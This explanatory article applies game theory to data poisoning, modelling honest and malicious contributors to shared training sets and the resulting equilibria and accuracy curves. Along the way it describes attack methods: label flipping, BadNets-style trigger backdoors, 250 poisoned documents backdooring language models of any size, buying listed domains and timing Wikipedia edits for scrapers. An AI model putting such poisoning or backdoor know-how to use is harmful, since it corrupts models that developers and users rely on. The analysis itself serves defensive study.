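# Game-theoretic models of data poisoning: how much data honest and malicious contributors supply to a shared training set

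## Shared training sets, poisoning and the game theory needed

Data poisoning means adding false data to a machine-learning model's training set, or altering data already in it, so that the model performs worse or misbehaves. Attackers have the opportunity because few developers produce all their own training data. Most pool it from phone users, hospitals, contractors and web page authors, and usually cannot tell which contributors are malicious.

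Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It models data poisoning as a game between honest and malicious contributors to a shared training set. Honest contributors pay to collect genuine data and want the model to be accurate, while malicious contributors pay to fabricate data and want it to be inaccurate. The curator assembles the training set and trains the model, and may also filter the data or pay and penalise contributors. The central question is how much data each side will supply and how accurate the model will then be.

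### Where outsiders supply the data

In crowdsourced sensing, a platform recruits people to gather observations, typically with their phones or cars. In *Exploring Equilibrium Strategies in Network Games with Generative AI*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2024) consider a platform that collects vehicle photographs to train an image classifier. Honest users send real photographs, and malicious users send synthetic ones to degrade the classifier. People may also send synthetic images to protect their privacy. *Generative AI for Secure and Privacy-Preserving Mobile Crowdsensing* (2024) describes a scheme in which participants mix synthetic vehicle images into their submissions for this reason, though the mixture can still affect the model's accuracy.

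False reports also occur in everyday crowdsourcing. *To Save Mobile Crowdsourcing from Cheap-talk* (2023) cites press coverage of the traffic app Waze, including a 2015 article about whether Miami police officers were flooding the app with fake police sightings. Fake sightings mislead drivers directly, but they count as data poisoning only if someone later trains a model on the reports.

Federated learning leaves the raw data with the people or organisations that hold it. A central server sends the current model to each participant (a "client"), which trains it on local data and sends back only the updated parameters, the numbers that define the model. The server combines these updates into a new shared model and repeats the cycle until the model is good enough. *Principles and Components of Federated Learning Architectures* (2025) gives the example of hospitals that jointly build a model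 to detect breast cancer in MRI images. Google has used the method on Android phones for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), and banks have used it to train fraud detectors. Google researchers now define the term more loosely, by privacy principles rather than by where the computation happens, but this section uses it to mean that clients train locally.

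Federated learning is attractive because the curator never sees the training data, but this privacy also makes it hard to police. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta in which the server has limited control over which devices take part. Some of these systems add up updates from thousands of clients per round using secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that hides individual updates from the server.

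A malicious client can exploit this by tampering with the training data, or with the model or the updates themselves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first "data poisoning" and the second "model poisoning". Data poisoning may be less effective in this setting. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, reports a finding that wrongly labelled data can do little damage because the server's averaging dilutes it.

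Text gathered from the web is the most open setting, since its contributors need not sign up or even know that they are contributing. Developers of large language models scrape text from a huge range of sites. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some published datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed domain and replace the page's content. GZERO Media describes research on how an attacker could time false edits to Wikipedia so that scrapers capture them.

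Some people are openly trying to poison models through the web. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that feeds false data to AI companies' web crawlers to try to sabotage their models, on the grounds that machine intelligence threatens humanity. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, founded the same month, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article's example of a success is a search engine's AI summary that said Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence about training, because a search summary can repeat a false page without any model having trained on it.

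### Lower accuracy or a hidden behaviour

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call it availability poisoning, because a sufficiently bad model is unusable. They describe a 2008 attack on spam filters in which researchers generated "spam" training emails full of words that normally appear in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to flag legitimate messages. In label flipping, a cruder method, the attacker attaches wrong labels to training examples. This needs little knowledge of the model but may require poisoning a large percentage of the examples. The damage from indiscriminate poisoning is usually easy to notice because it shows up in standard measures of performance.

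A backdoor is much harder to notice. The attacker plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it because they do not contain the trigger. In the BadNets attack of 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choosing. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

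Researchers usually classify backdoors as targeted poisoning, a wider category that also includes attacks on a few chosen inputs without any trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows this classification and treats label flipping as indiscriminate poisoning.

The difference between indiscriminate and backdoor poisoning is fundamental to a game-theoretic model because it changes the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attacker wants low accuracy, which the honest contributor is trying to prevent. The attacker in Souly and colleagues' experiments wants the model to work normally whenever the trigger is absent, so that nobody becomes suspicious. That attacker and the honest contributor therefore both want high accuracy on ordinary inputs. A game in which the two sides fight over accuracy models indiscriminate poisoning but describes backdoors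 poorly.

### What a fixed fraction of bad data leaves out

Researchers who test an attack or a defence commonly pick a fraction of bad data or bad participants and measure the damage. *XFED* (2026), a study of model poisoning in federated learning, varies the share of malicious clients from 1% to 30% and finds that its attack does more harm as the share rises. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on language-model pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% would mean 260 million tokens of poison. An attacker would have to produce all of that text and get it onto pages that the developer scrapes.

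This is a good way to measure how much harm a given fraction of bad data does, but it does not help a curator predict that fraction, which depends on the decisions of both honest and malicious contributors. Suppose a training set holds 900 genuine items and 100 false ones, so 10% of it is bad. If half the genuine items disappear, the bad fraction rises to about 18%, even though the malicious contributor has done nothing new.

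Genuine data disappear when supplying them becomes expensive or unattractive. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *scraping* page, Tori Noble describes website operators who want to lock out AI crawlers because they fear losing advertising and licensing revenue. The crawlers also strain the sites' servers, and upgrades cost money. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes "data strikes", in which people withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a technology company. It also discusses poisoning as a tactic for the same purpose, so one person might move from the honest side to the malicious one. It cites a survey in which 30% of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of some technology in protest against the company behind it.

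The supply of false data also depends on cost. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the marginal cost of machine-generated content, the cost of one more item, at near zero. An attacker who once had to write every false item by hand can now produce far more.

Each side may also react to the other. An honest contributor who hears that a lot of false data is being submitted might collect more data to dilute it, give up on the model, or leave the extra work to other honest contributors (free riding). A malicious contributor might attack a small training set but not a very large one, where the attack would have little chance of working. Assuming that a fixed fraction of the data is malicious rules out all of these reactions.

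### A game in one table

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome, after subtracting costs. Yang and colleagues use "action" for roughly what is here called a strategy, and "utility" for a payoff.

In a simple example, one honest and one malicious contributor can each supply much or little data. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The honest contributor's payoff is the model's accuracy in percentage points, minus 10 if they supply much data. The malicious contributor's payoff is the negative of that accuracy, minus 15 if they supply much data.

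| Honest contributor supplies | Malicious contributor supplies | Accuracy | Honest payoff | Malicious payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| much | much | 80 | 70 | −95 |
| much | little | 90 | 80 | −90 |
| little | much | 60 | 60 | −75 |
| little | little | 85 | 85 | −85 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff when the other player's choice is held fixed. If the malicious contributor supplies much, the honest contributor gets 70 from supplying much and 60 from supplying little, so "much" is the best response. If the malicious contributor supplies little, the honest contributor gets 80 from supplying much and 85 from supplying little, so "little" is the best response. The malicious contributor does best by choosing the opposite of what the honest contributor chooses. If the honest contributor supplies much, the malicious contributor gets −90 from supplying little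 and −95 from supplying much. If the honest contributor supplies little, the malicious contributor gets −75 from supplying much and −85 from supplying little.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. With these payoffs, no row of the table is an equilibrium. When both supply much, the malicious contributor does better to cut back and save the 15 points. Once it does, the honest contributor cuts back too. That makes an attack worthwhile again, and the honest contributor responds to the new attack by going back to supplying much.

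The players can instead use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the honest contributor supplies much data with probability 2/3 and the malicious contributor does so with probability 1/3. The honest contributor then expects about 76.7 and the malicious contributor about −88.3 from either choice. Neither can do better by changing its own probabilities, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The probabilities can also represent each player's uncertainty about what the other will do, so the idea is useful even if nobody chooses at random.

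Without costs, the players care only about accuracy. One player's gain is then exactly the other's loss, so the game is "zero-sum". If both supply much, accuracy is 80. It would fall to 60 if the honest contributor switched to "little", and rise to 90 if the malicious contributor did. This pair of choices is a saddle point, meaning that one player cannot raise a common quantity, here the accuracy, by switching alone, and the other cannot lower it. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the game without costs.

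### Who moves first

So far the two contributors have moved simultaneously. In game theory, this means that each decides without knowing the other's choice, even if they act at different times. In a sequential game, one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. The first mover can work out the reply to each option in advance and choose accordingly.

The order of moves changes the outcome of the table game with its costs restored. If the honest contributor moves first and supplies much, the malicious contributor supplies little and the honest contributor's payoff is 80. If the honest contributor supplies little, the malicious contributor attacks and the payoff is 60. The honest contributor therefore supplies much, and accuracy is 90. If the malicious contributor moves first, its payoff is −95 from supplying much and −85 from supplying little, so both contributors supply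 little and accuracy is 85. These outcomes depend on the first move being visible and hard to reverse. The other player has no reason to believe a mere announcement that one will supply much.

The realistic order of moves depends on the setting. Two strangers who upload photographs to the same platform probably know nothing of each other's uploads, so a simultaneous game fits. Someone who edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy moves after the honest editors and leaves them little time to respond. If a model keeps learning from new data, both sides may keep moving indefinitely, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* mentions research that treats this kind of poisoning as a sequence of decisions.

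### Notation

Real contributors can choose among many amounts, and a few symbols make that easier to handle:

- h is the number of genuine items that the honest contributor supplies.
- m is the number of false items that the malicious contributor supplies.
- c_h, the collection cost, is what one more genuine item costs the honest contributor.
- c_m, the fabrication cost, is what one more false item costs the malicious contributor.
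- a(h, m), the accuracy function, gives the trained model's accuracy for each pair of amounts.

Both costs are in the same unit as the value the players place on accuracy, so that we can subtract them from it. If "much" in the table means 200 more items than "little", the honest contributor's 10 points correspond to a c_h of 0.05 points per item, and the malicious contributor's 15 points to a c_m of 0.075.

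## What honest and malicious contributors want

The table game gave both contributors an equal stake in accuracy, but real contributors differ in how much they care about it. Let v be the value that the honest contributor places on one more percentage point, and w the value that the malicious contributor places on one point less. The payoffs are then:

- honest payoff = v·a(h, m) − c_h·h
- malicious payoff = −w·a(h, m) − c_m·m

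Yang and colleagues used these payoffs, with v = w = 1, in an experiment with vehicle photographs. The honest payoff is conventional. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026), for example, defines the payoff of each of the many contributors to a shared model, before any payments, as the accuracy they get minus the cost of the data they supply. The malicious payoff is more debatable because it assumes the attacker wants low accuracy for its own sake.

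### Costs in units of accuracy

Suppose the honest contributor values a point of accuracy at $20 and a genuine photograph costs $1 to collect. Their payoff in dollars is 20·a(h, m) − h. Dividing by 20 gives a(h, m) − 0.05·h. The division doesn't change which h gives the highest payoff, so the honest contributor's best responses stay the same. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) likewise note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that multiplying a player's payoff by a constant has no strategic effect in their model of an attacker and a classifier.

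The same works for the malicious contributor. If they value a lost point at $4 and a fake photograph costs $0.30, dividing by 4 gives −a(h, m) − 0.075·m. The costs of 0.05 and 0.075 points per item are the ones from the table game. From here on, c_h and c_m mean costs after this division:

- honest payoff = a(h, m) − c_h·h
- malicious payoff = −a(h, m) − c_m·m

A low c_m can therefore mean that fabrication is cheap or that the attacker is very determined. Halving the price of a fake has the same effect on behaviour as doubling w. But after the division we can no longer compare the two players' payoffs in money, because a point of accuracy is worth $20 to one of them and $4 to the other.

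### Why the game is not zero-sum

Adding the two payoffs cancels the accuracy terms and leaves only the costs, −c_h·h − c_m·m, so the total falls whenever either contributor supplies more data. In the table game, the total is 0 when both supply little and −25 when both supply a lot.

Both players can therefore be worse off for competing. In the mixed equilibrium of the table game, the honest contributor expects about 76.7 and the malicious contributor about −88.3. If both supplied little, they would get 85 and −85, which is better for both. No change could benefit both players in a zero-sum game. But supplying little is not stable here, because the malicious contributor could raise their payoff from −85 to −75 by attacking.

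### A zero-sum game with the same equilibria

Although the payoffs do not sum to a constant, the game has exactly the same equilibria as a game in which they do. Imagine that whatever each contributor spends goes to the other contributor instead of disappearing. The honest contributor would then receive

F(h, m) = a(h, m) − c_h·h + c_m·m

and the malicious contributor would receive −F(h, m). This imaginary game is zero-sum. The proof that it has the same equilibria as the real one takes three steps.

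1. The honest contributor's real payoff equals F(h, m) − c_m·m. Hold m fixed. The term c_m·m is then just a number that the honest contributor cannot change, so the h that maximises their real payoff is the h that maximises F.
2. The malicious contributor's real payoff equals −F(h, m) − c_h·h. Hold h fixed. The term c_h·h is now the number that the malicious contributor cannot change, so the m that maximises their real payoff is the m that minimises F.
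3. Each player therefore has the same best responses in both games, so the equilibria are the same too.

The proof also covers mixed strategies, because the player cannot influence the opponent's expected cost even when the opponent chooses at random.

The table game confirms this. F is 85 if both contributors supply much data, 80 if only the honest one does, 75 if only the malicious one does, and 85 if neither does. In the solution to the original game, the honest contributor supplies much data with probability 2/3 and the malicious contributor with probability 1/3. Either probability alone makes F average about 81.7, whatever the other contributor does.

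Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) study this kind of equivalence in general in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*. They move costs between players in the same way in one of their examples, a contest in which players spend effort to win shares of a prize. The data game becomes such a contest if accuracy equals the clean share, h/(h+m). The malicious contributor's −h/(h+m) then equals m/(h+m) − 1, so the two sides compete for shares of the training set.

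The data game is also strategically zero-sum, a class of games that Moulin and Vial (1978) defined in *Strategically zero-sum games*. They studied schemes in which a mediator uses a random draw to coordinate the players' choices. They proved that strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which a large family of such schemes cannot improve on an equilibrium where each player plays every strategy with some probability. The table game's only equilibrium is of this kind. A mediator who can only give advice therefore cannot produce the truce that would benefit both contributors, and someone would have to enforce it.

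According to *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019), this class includes all "strictly competitive" games, in which each player dislikes any change the other likes. The data game is not strictly competitive, since both contributors prefer the truce to an all-out contest. Only the choice of best response works as if their interests were completely opposed.

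### What follows for the equilibria

Every equilibrium is a saddle point of F, but usually not of accuracy. An honest contributor could often raise accuracy by supplying more data, but the gain would be smaller than the cost of supplying it.

If there are several equilibria, they are interchangeable. Suppose (h₁, m₁) and (h₂, m₂) are both equilibria. Because each player is choosing a best response in both of them,

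F(h₁, m₁) ≤ F(h₁, m₂) ≤ F(h₂, m₂) ≤ F(h₂, m₁) ≤ F(h₁, m₁).

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four values are equal. Therefore h₁ and m₂ are also best responses to each other, so (h₁, m₂) is an equilibrium. By the same argument, (h₂, m₁) is too.

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models an email provider that chooses a spam filter while senders change their emails to get past it. This is evasion rather than poisoning, because the senders change the emails the filter will meet later, not its training data. The two sides' goals conflict but are not exact opposites. If such a game has two equilibria and each player follows a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly. The paper therefore identifies conditions under which there is only one equilibrium, but they are demanding. One is that the two sides' loss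 functions, which measure how bad each prediction is for them, have the same curvature. The data game avoids this problem because contributors who aim at different equilibria still end up in an equilibrium.

But interchangeable equilibria are not equally good for the players. The honest contributor's real payoff is F − c_m·m, so among equilibria with the same F, they prefer the one with the least false data. The malicious contributor likewise prefers the one with the least genuine data.

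An equilibrium without randomising exists under the following conditions:

- Each contributor can supply any amount from zero up to some maximum.
- Accuracy is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in either amount never makes it jump.
- Accuracy is concave in h, so each extra genuine item helps no more than the one before.
- Accuracy is convex in m, so each extra false item does no more harm than the one before.

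The costs in F are linear, so F is concave and convex in the same variables as accuracy. The minimax theorem, which began with John von Neumann's work in 1928, then guarantees a saddle point. If the concavity and convexity are strict, Hwang and Rey-Bellet's results imply that there is only one.

The table game has no such equilibrium because each player has only two options. If they could also choose amounts in between, and accuracy changed linearly as either player moved from little to much, the honest contributor would supply two-thirds of the extra 200 items, about 133, and the malicious contributor one-third, about 67. Accuracy would be about 83.3, and neither would need to randomise.

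Concavity in h is a common assumption, and Vincent and colleagues cite many studies that found diminishing returns from additional data. Convexity in m is a less safe assumption. A model might withstand a few false items and then fail abruptly, so later items would do more harm than early ones. The game would still have a mixed equilibrium, but it might not have a pure one. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) describes a similar problem in a zero-sum traffic game, where one player routes part of the traffic to minimise their own delay and the other routes the rest to maximise it. A pure equilibrium exists if delays rise linearly with traffic, but the paper reports a two-road example with convex delays that has none.

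The equivalence does not justify planning for the worst case in the honest contributor's own payoff. In the table game, the honest contributor gets at least 70 by supplying much and at least 60 by supplying little, so a cautious one would always supply much. But they get 70 only if the malicious contributor gives up 15 points to lower accuracy from 90 to 80, which leaves the malicious contributor worse off. Brückner and colleagues call such planning overly pessimistic when the players' goals are not exactly opposed. Still, a malicious contributor who foresaw this caution would supply little, and the honest contributor would get 80, more than in the mixed equilibrium. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) constructs other games in which two players who both plan for the worst case do better than two who play an equilibrium.

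### Do the players know each other's goals?

Brückner and colleagues assume that both players know both cost functions, which *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard convention. This is a strong assumption for strangers who upload photographs to the same platform. An honest contributor can respond to a given m without knowing the attacker's goals, but needs to know them to predict m. Dividing by w helps a little, because a single number, c_m, then summarises both the attacker's determination and their expenses.

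The proof still holds if the honest contributor does not know whether an attacker exists. If an attacker is present with probability p, the honest payoff becomes p·a(h, m) + (1 − p)·a(h, 0) − c_h·h. The new term, (1 − p)·a(h, 0), depends only on h, so the earlier argument works once we multiply the malicious payoff by p. Dritsoula and colleagues' model has the same structure, with a defender who faces either an attacker or an ordinary user. They warn that they could not reduce it to a single payoff table if there were two or more types of strategic attacker.

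*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) assigns each client a private type, benevolent or malicious, and the server knows only the probability of each. Both types receive a payoff equal to a payment minus a cost, so malicious clients place no value on harm itself.

### Is there one player on each side?

Brückner and colleagues treat all email senders, legitimate and abusive, as one player. This is reasonable if the people on one side coordinate and share their costs. Honest contributors usually do neither, so each is tempted to free ride.

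The equivalence is also much less useful with more than two players. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) notes that any game with n players becomes a zero-sum game with n + 1 if we add a dummy player who absorbs whatever the others gain or lose. Knowing that a game with three or more players is zero-sum therefore tells us almost nothing about it, and the argument for interchangeable equilibria no longer applies. Even without an attacker, a pure equilibrium may not exist, as *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proves with three contributors who each want the model to reach a target accuracy.

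Target accuracies also conflict with the assumption that v and w are constant. A hospital might gain nothing from accuracy above the level its regulator requires, while an attacker might care only about pushing accuracy below the level at which people stop using the model. If these thresholds differ, the two sides' interests are no longer opposite multiples of the same quantity, so the proof fails.

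### Is overall accuracy the right measure of harm?

A backdoor attacker wants the hidden behaviour to work and the model to seem normal. Let b(h, m) be the backdoor's success rate on inputs that contain the trigger, and let s be the value the attacker places on ordinary accuracy because it helps the backdoor stay hidden. Then:

- backdoor attacker's payoff = b(h, m) + s·a(h, m) − c_m·m

Hwang and Rey-Bellet provide a test of whether a two-player game is equivalent to a zero-sum game in this way. Take any two amounts of genuine data, h and h′, and any two amounts of false data, m and m′. Let S be the sum of both players' payoffs. The game passes if

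S(h, m) − S(h′, m) − S(h, m′) + S(h′, m′) = 0

for every such choice. With an indiscriminate attacker, S contains only the two costs. Each cost depends on one player's choice, so it appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels. With a backdoor attacker, S also contains (1 + s)·a(h, m) + b(h, m). The accuracy terms now add up because both players want accuracy to be high, and the result is generally not zero.

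Using F anyway can give badly wrong predictions. If the poison does not affect ordinary accuracy, more false data only raises F, through the term c_m·m, so a player minimising F supplies none. The game would then predict no attack, yet a backdoor attacker would willingly supply the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Honest contributors could not dilute the attack, since the largest language model needed hardly more poison than the smallest despite training on 20 times as much clean data.

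If b depends only on m and accuracy depends only on h, the game passes Hwang and Rey-Bellet's test trivially. Neither player's choice affects the other's best response, so there is no strategic interaction to analyse.

The equivalence can hold again, in a more useful form, if the honest contributor knows about the threat and loses exactly what the attacker gains from it. For example, the honest contributor's payoff might be a(h) − b(h, m) − c_h·h, while the attacker's is b(h, m) minus its own cost. The two sides then compete over the backdoor's success rate instead of accuracy. This is a strong assumption, because honest contributors probably cannot tell that the backdoor exists.

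A milder version of the problem arises without backdoors. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* measures each contributor's accuracy on their own task. A hospital may care about accuracy on its own patients while an attacker tries to lower average accuracy across all hospitals, and the two accuracies don't always rise and fall together.

### Malice, protest, rivalry and profit

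The payoff −a(h, m) − c_m·m describes pure malice, where the damage is the goal. Chakrabarty and colleagues' traffic game models malice in the same way, except that the malicious player controls a fixed share of the traffic and its payoff has no c_m·m term. They found that when delays are linear, this player can do no more harm than self-interested drivers would. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to training data.

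For a protester, damage is a way to change what a company does. Nightshade subtly alters artists' images so that a model trained on them mistakes one thing for another. *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (Axios, 2023) describes it as a way to penalise developers who use artists' work without permission. DailyAI reports that its creators told critics the goal was "not to break models" but to make unlicensed data costlier, so that licensing becomes a viable alternative. In the payoff function, a protester's w depends on the company's behaviour and might fall to zero once the company pays for licences. Vincent and colleagues include threats in their definition of data leverage, and a successful threat may make poisoning unnecessary. The malicious payoff therefore describes a protester fairly well during a campaign, but it omits the settlement that both sides might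 prefer.

A rival wants the shared model to be worse than their own. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that the game is zero-sum if both players care only about the difference between their payoffs. But a rival who also uses the shared model loses something when it gets worse.

People who poison for profit may not care about overall accuracy. Vincent and colleagues describe "shilling", in which someone feeds a recommender system false data so that it promotes their products. Such a seller wants one particular error and would be happy for the other recommendations to stay good, since that keeps customers coming back. Similarly, Brückner and colleagues point out that the profit of fraudsters who exploit stolen account details is not simply the reverse of the email provider's success at filtering spam.

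Profit-seekers may also need the curator to accept their data. In *Game of Coding* (2026), the adversary gains from both a larger error and a higher chance of acceptance, so submitting the most damaging data possible can lower its payoff. Dritsoula and colleagues' equivalence assumes that an attacker keeps the reward even when caught. They consider this reasonable for a publisher of fake news, who has already earned the advertising money, but not for a spammer whose email nobody sees.

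Aryal and colleagues study a contributor who wants to shift the model's results slightly, such as a person who wants somewhat more generous loan scores. In the simplest version, the model has one parameter between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely beforehand, and the contributor's ideal value is higher than the learner's by a fixed amount. If that amount is below 1/4, the contributor's data can still convey some accurate information in equilibrium. At 1/4 or above, the learner does best to ignore the data.

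## How accuracy depends on the amounts of genuine and false data

A contributor deciding whether to supply one more item compares its cost with the resulting change in accuracy, which depends on the accuracy function a(h, m). The argument for an equilibrium without randomising required little of this function beyond concavity in h and convexity in m. Researchers have derived or measured several candidate functions, which differ even on whether the first false item does more harm than the hundredth. That difference largely determines whether a small attack is worth making.

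### Genuine data alone

Without false data, accuracy rises with h, but more and more slowly. For language models, the standard description of this learning curve is the Chinchilla law, which researchers estimated from more than 400 models. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, write it as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are estimated constants. One of these, E, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

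Only the term B/D^β depends on the amount of data, D. In one published fit, β is 0.28, so doubling the data reduces this term by about 18%. The benefit of one more token shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/D^1.28, so with ten times the data it is about one-nineteenth as large.

If accuracy follows the same kind of curve, a(h, 0) is some maximum minus B/h^β. With no attacker, an honest contributor keeps collecting data until the next item would add less than c_h to accuracy. If β is 0.28, halving c_h raises the amount they supply by about 72%.

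### When only the share of false data matters

In 1964, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in which each data item comes from a false source with probability r and otherwise from a genuine one. If one honest contributor supplies h items and one malicious contributor supplies m, r is the false share, m/(h+m). In a very large training set, accuracy depends only on r, so 100 false items among 1,000 reduce accuracy as much as 100,000 among a million.

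In a training set with h genuine and m false items, one more genuine item raises the clean share by about m/(h+m)², and one more false item lowers it by about h/(h+m)². With 900 genuine and 100 false items, a false item therefore moves the share about nine times as far as a genuine one. When false items are a small minority, it takes many genuine items to offset each additional false one.

With a small training set, accuracy depends on the amount of genuine data as well as its share. If it depended only on the share, then with no false data (m = 0) accuracy would be the same for one genuine item as for a million, because the share is 1 in both cases. A realistic function has to combine the share with the learning curve.

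The share does set a limit on what any learner can promise. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε if the false share is ε/(1+ε) or more. The idea behind the proof is simple:

1. Take two candidate rules for labelling the data that agree everywhere except on one group of inputs, which makes up a share ε of the genuine data. About εh genuine items then belong to this group.
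2. The attacker supplies εh items from the same group, with the labels that the wrong rule would give them.
3. The training set now supports both rules equally and looks the same whichever is right. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error of ε.

If the number of false items m is εh, where h is the number of genuine items and ε is the target error, false items make up ε/(1+ε) of the total. With a target error of 5% and 1,000 genuine items, 50 false items are enough, or about 4.8% of the total.

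Equivalently, if m false items are well chosen, no learner can rule out an error of about m/h. If we use 1 − m/h as a worst-case accuracy function, each false item lowers accuracy by 1/h, however many came before it, and doubling h halves the damage. This function also satisfies the concavity and convexity conditions.

This function is pessimistic because it holds only if the attacker knows which rules the learner is choosing between and can pick the inputs as well as the labels. A curator with other reasons to prefer one rule can also do better than guessing.

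### Effective sample size

False items with careless or random labels do less lasting harm. Subramanyam and colleagues measure that harm with the effective sample size, the number of clean items that would train the model as well as the contaminated set does. Suppose there are two possible labels and each of D items has its label flipped with probability η, independently of the input. For η below one half, the effective sample size is D(1−2η)².

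If the two labels are coded as +1 and −1, randomly flipping each label with probability η multiplies the average label for any kind of input by 1 − 2η. A learner that knows η can correct for this by dividing by 1 − 2η, but the division also magnifies the random error in the average. Because random error falls with the square root of the number of items, the learner needs 1/(1−2η)² times as many items to match the accuracy it would have had without flipping.

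The formula converts directly into the contributors' amounts, with D = h + m:

- If the m false items have random labels, half of them are right by chance, so η = m/(2(h+m)) and 1 − 2η = h/(h+m). The effective sample size is h²/(h+m).
- If the m false items all have flipped labels, η = m/(h+m) and 1 − 2η = (h−m)/(h+m). The effective sample size is (h−m)²/(h+m), as long as m is below h.

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 genuine items. The two "excess error" columns give the error above its unavoidable minimum, relative to a clean set. These values hold if the excess error falls with effective sample size as in the Chinchilla law, with β = 0.28. That exponent comes from language models, so the two columns only illustrate the shape of the curve.

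| False items | Effective sample, random labels | Effective sample, flipped labels | Excess error, random labels | Excess error, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 909 | 736 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 200 | 833 | 533 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| 300 | 769 | 377 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| 500 | 667 | 167 | 1.12 | 1.65 |
| 900 | 526 | 5 | 1.20 | 4.35 |

The first item with a random label cancels the effect of one genuine item, and the first with a flipped label cancels the effect of three. A malicious contributor should therefore be willing to pay about three times as much for a flipped label as for a random one.

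With random labels, each further hundred items lowers accuracy slightly less than the last, so accuracy is convex in m. By contrast, each further hundred flipped labels lowers accuracy more than the last, until at m = h the labels carry no information. Label flipping, one of the simplest attacks, therefore violates the convexity condition, so an equilibrium without randomising may not exist.

A modest attack with flipped or random labels also gives the honest contributor a reason to collect more data. With 100 flipped labels in the set, one more genuine item adds only 0.97 effective items, but the smaller effective sample puts the model on a steeper part of the learning curve. With β = 0.28, the accuracy gain from the next genuine item is therefore about 43% larger than it would be without the attack. With 100 random labels, the gain is about 12% larger.

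More data can always make up for labels flipped at random. A million items with 10% of their labels flipped this way are as useful as 640,000 clean ones. Under Kearns and Li's assumptions, if 10% of the items are false, no learner can guarantee an error below about 11%, however large the training set grows. Their attacker concentrates the false items where the learner is most easily misled, while random flipping spreads them evenly. The 640,000 figure also assumes that the learner knows the share of labels flipped, and a curator who doesn't know it may do worse.

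Subramanyam and colleagues measured the effect of corrupted data on small language models, with 63 training runs on English-to-German translation and 63 on next-token prediction. They corrupted between 0% and 50% of the samples, replacing half the tokens in each corrupted sample with blanks for translation and random tokens for prediction. They replaced the data term of the Chinchilla law with B/(D^β·Q^γ), where Q is the share of uncorrupted samples, and estimated γ at about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for prediction. Since theory suggests a γ of 1 or more, they concluded that the models were more robust than expected.

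The theoretical exponent describes how effective sample size depends on Q. The loss formula then raises effective sample size to the power β, so the estimated γ already includes β and can't be compared directly with the theoretical exponent. Dividing γ by the estimated β, which is 0.25 for translation and 0.40 for prediction, gives comparable exponents of about 0.69 and 1.01.

An exponent of 1 makes the effective sample size D·Q, which equals h. In the prediction task, adding corrupted samples to a fixed amount of genuine text would therefore have had almost no effect. In the translation task, the corrupted samples would even have helped a little, which is plausible because half of each sample was still intact. Scattered random noise seems ineffective for poisoning language models, so a malicious contributor would gain little by paying for it.

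### Damage as a power of the false share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage from cruder poison. They trained language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on 8.7 billion to about 40 billion tokens. The poison was chat-style exchanges in which the answer was either gibberish or a French translation of English text. It made up a larger share of the data than is usual in backdoor research because the aim was to degrade the whole model.

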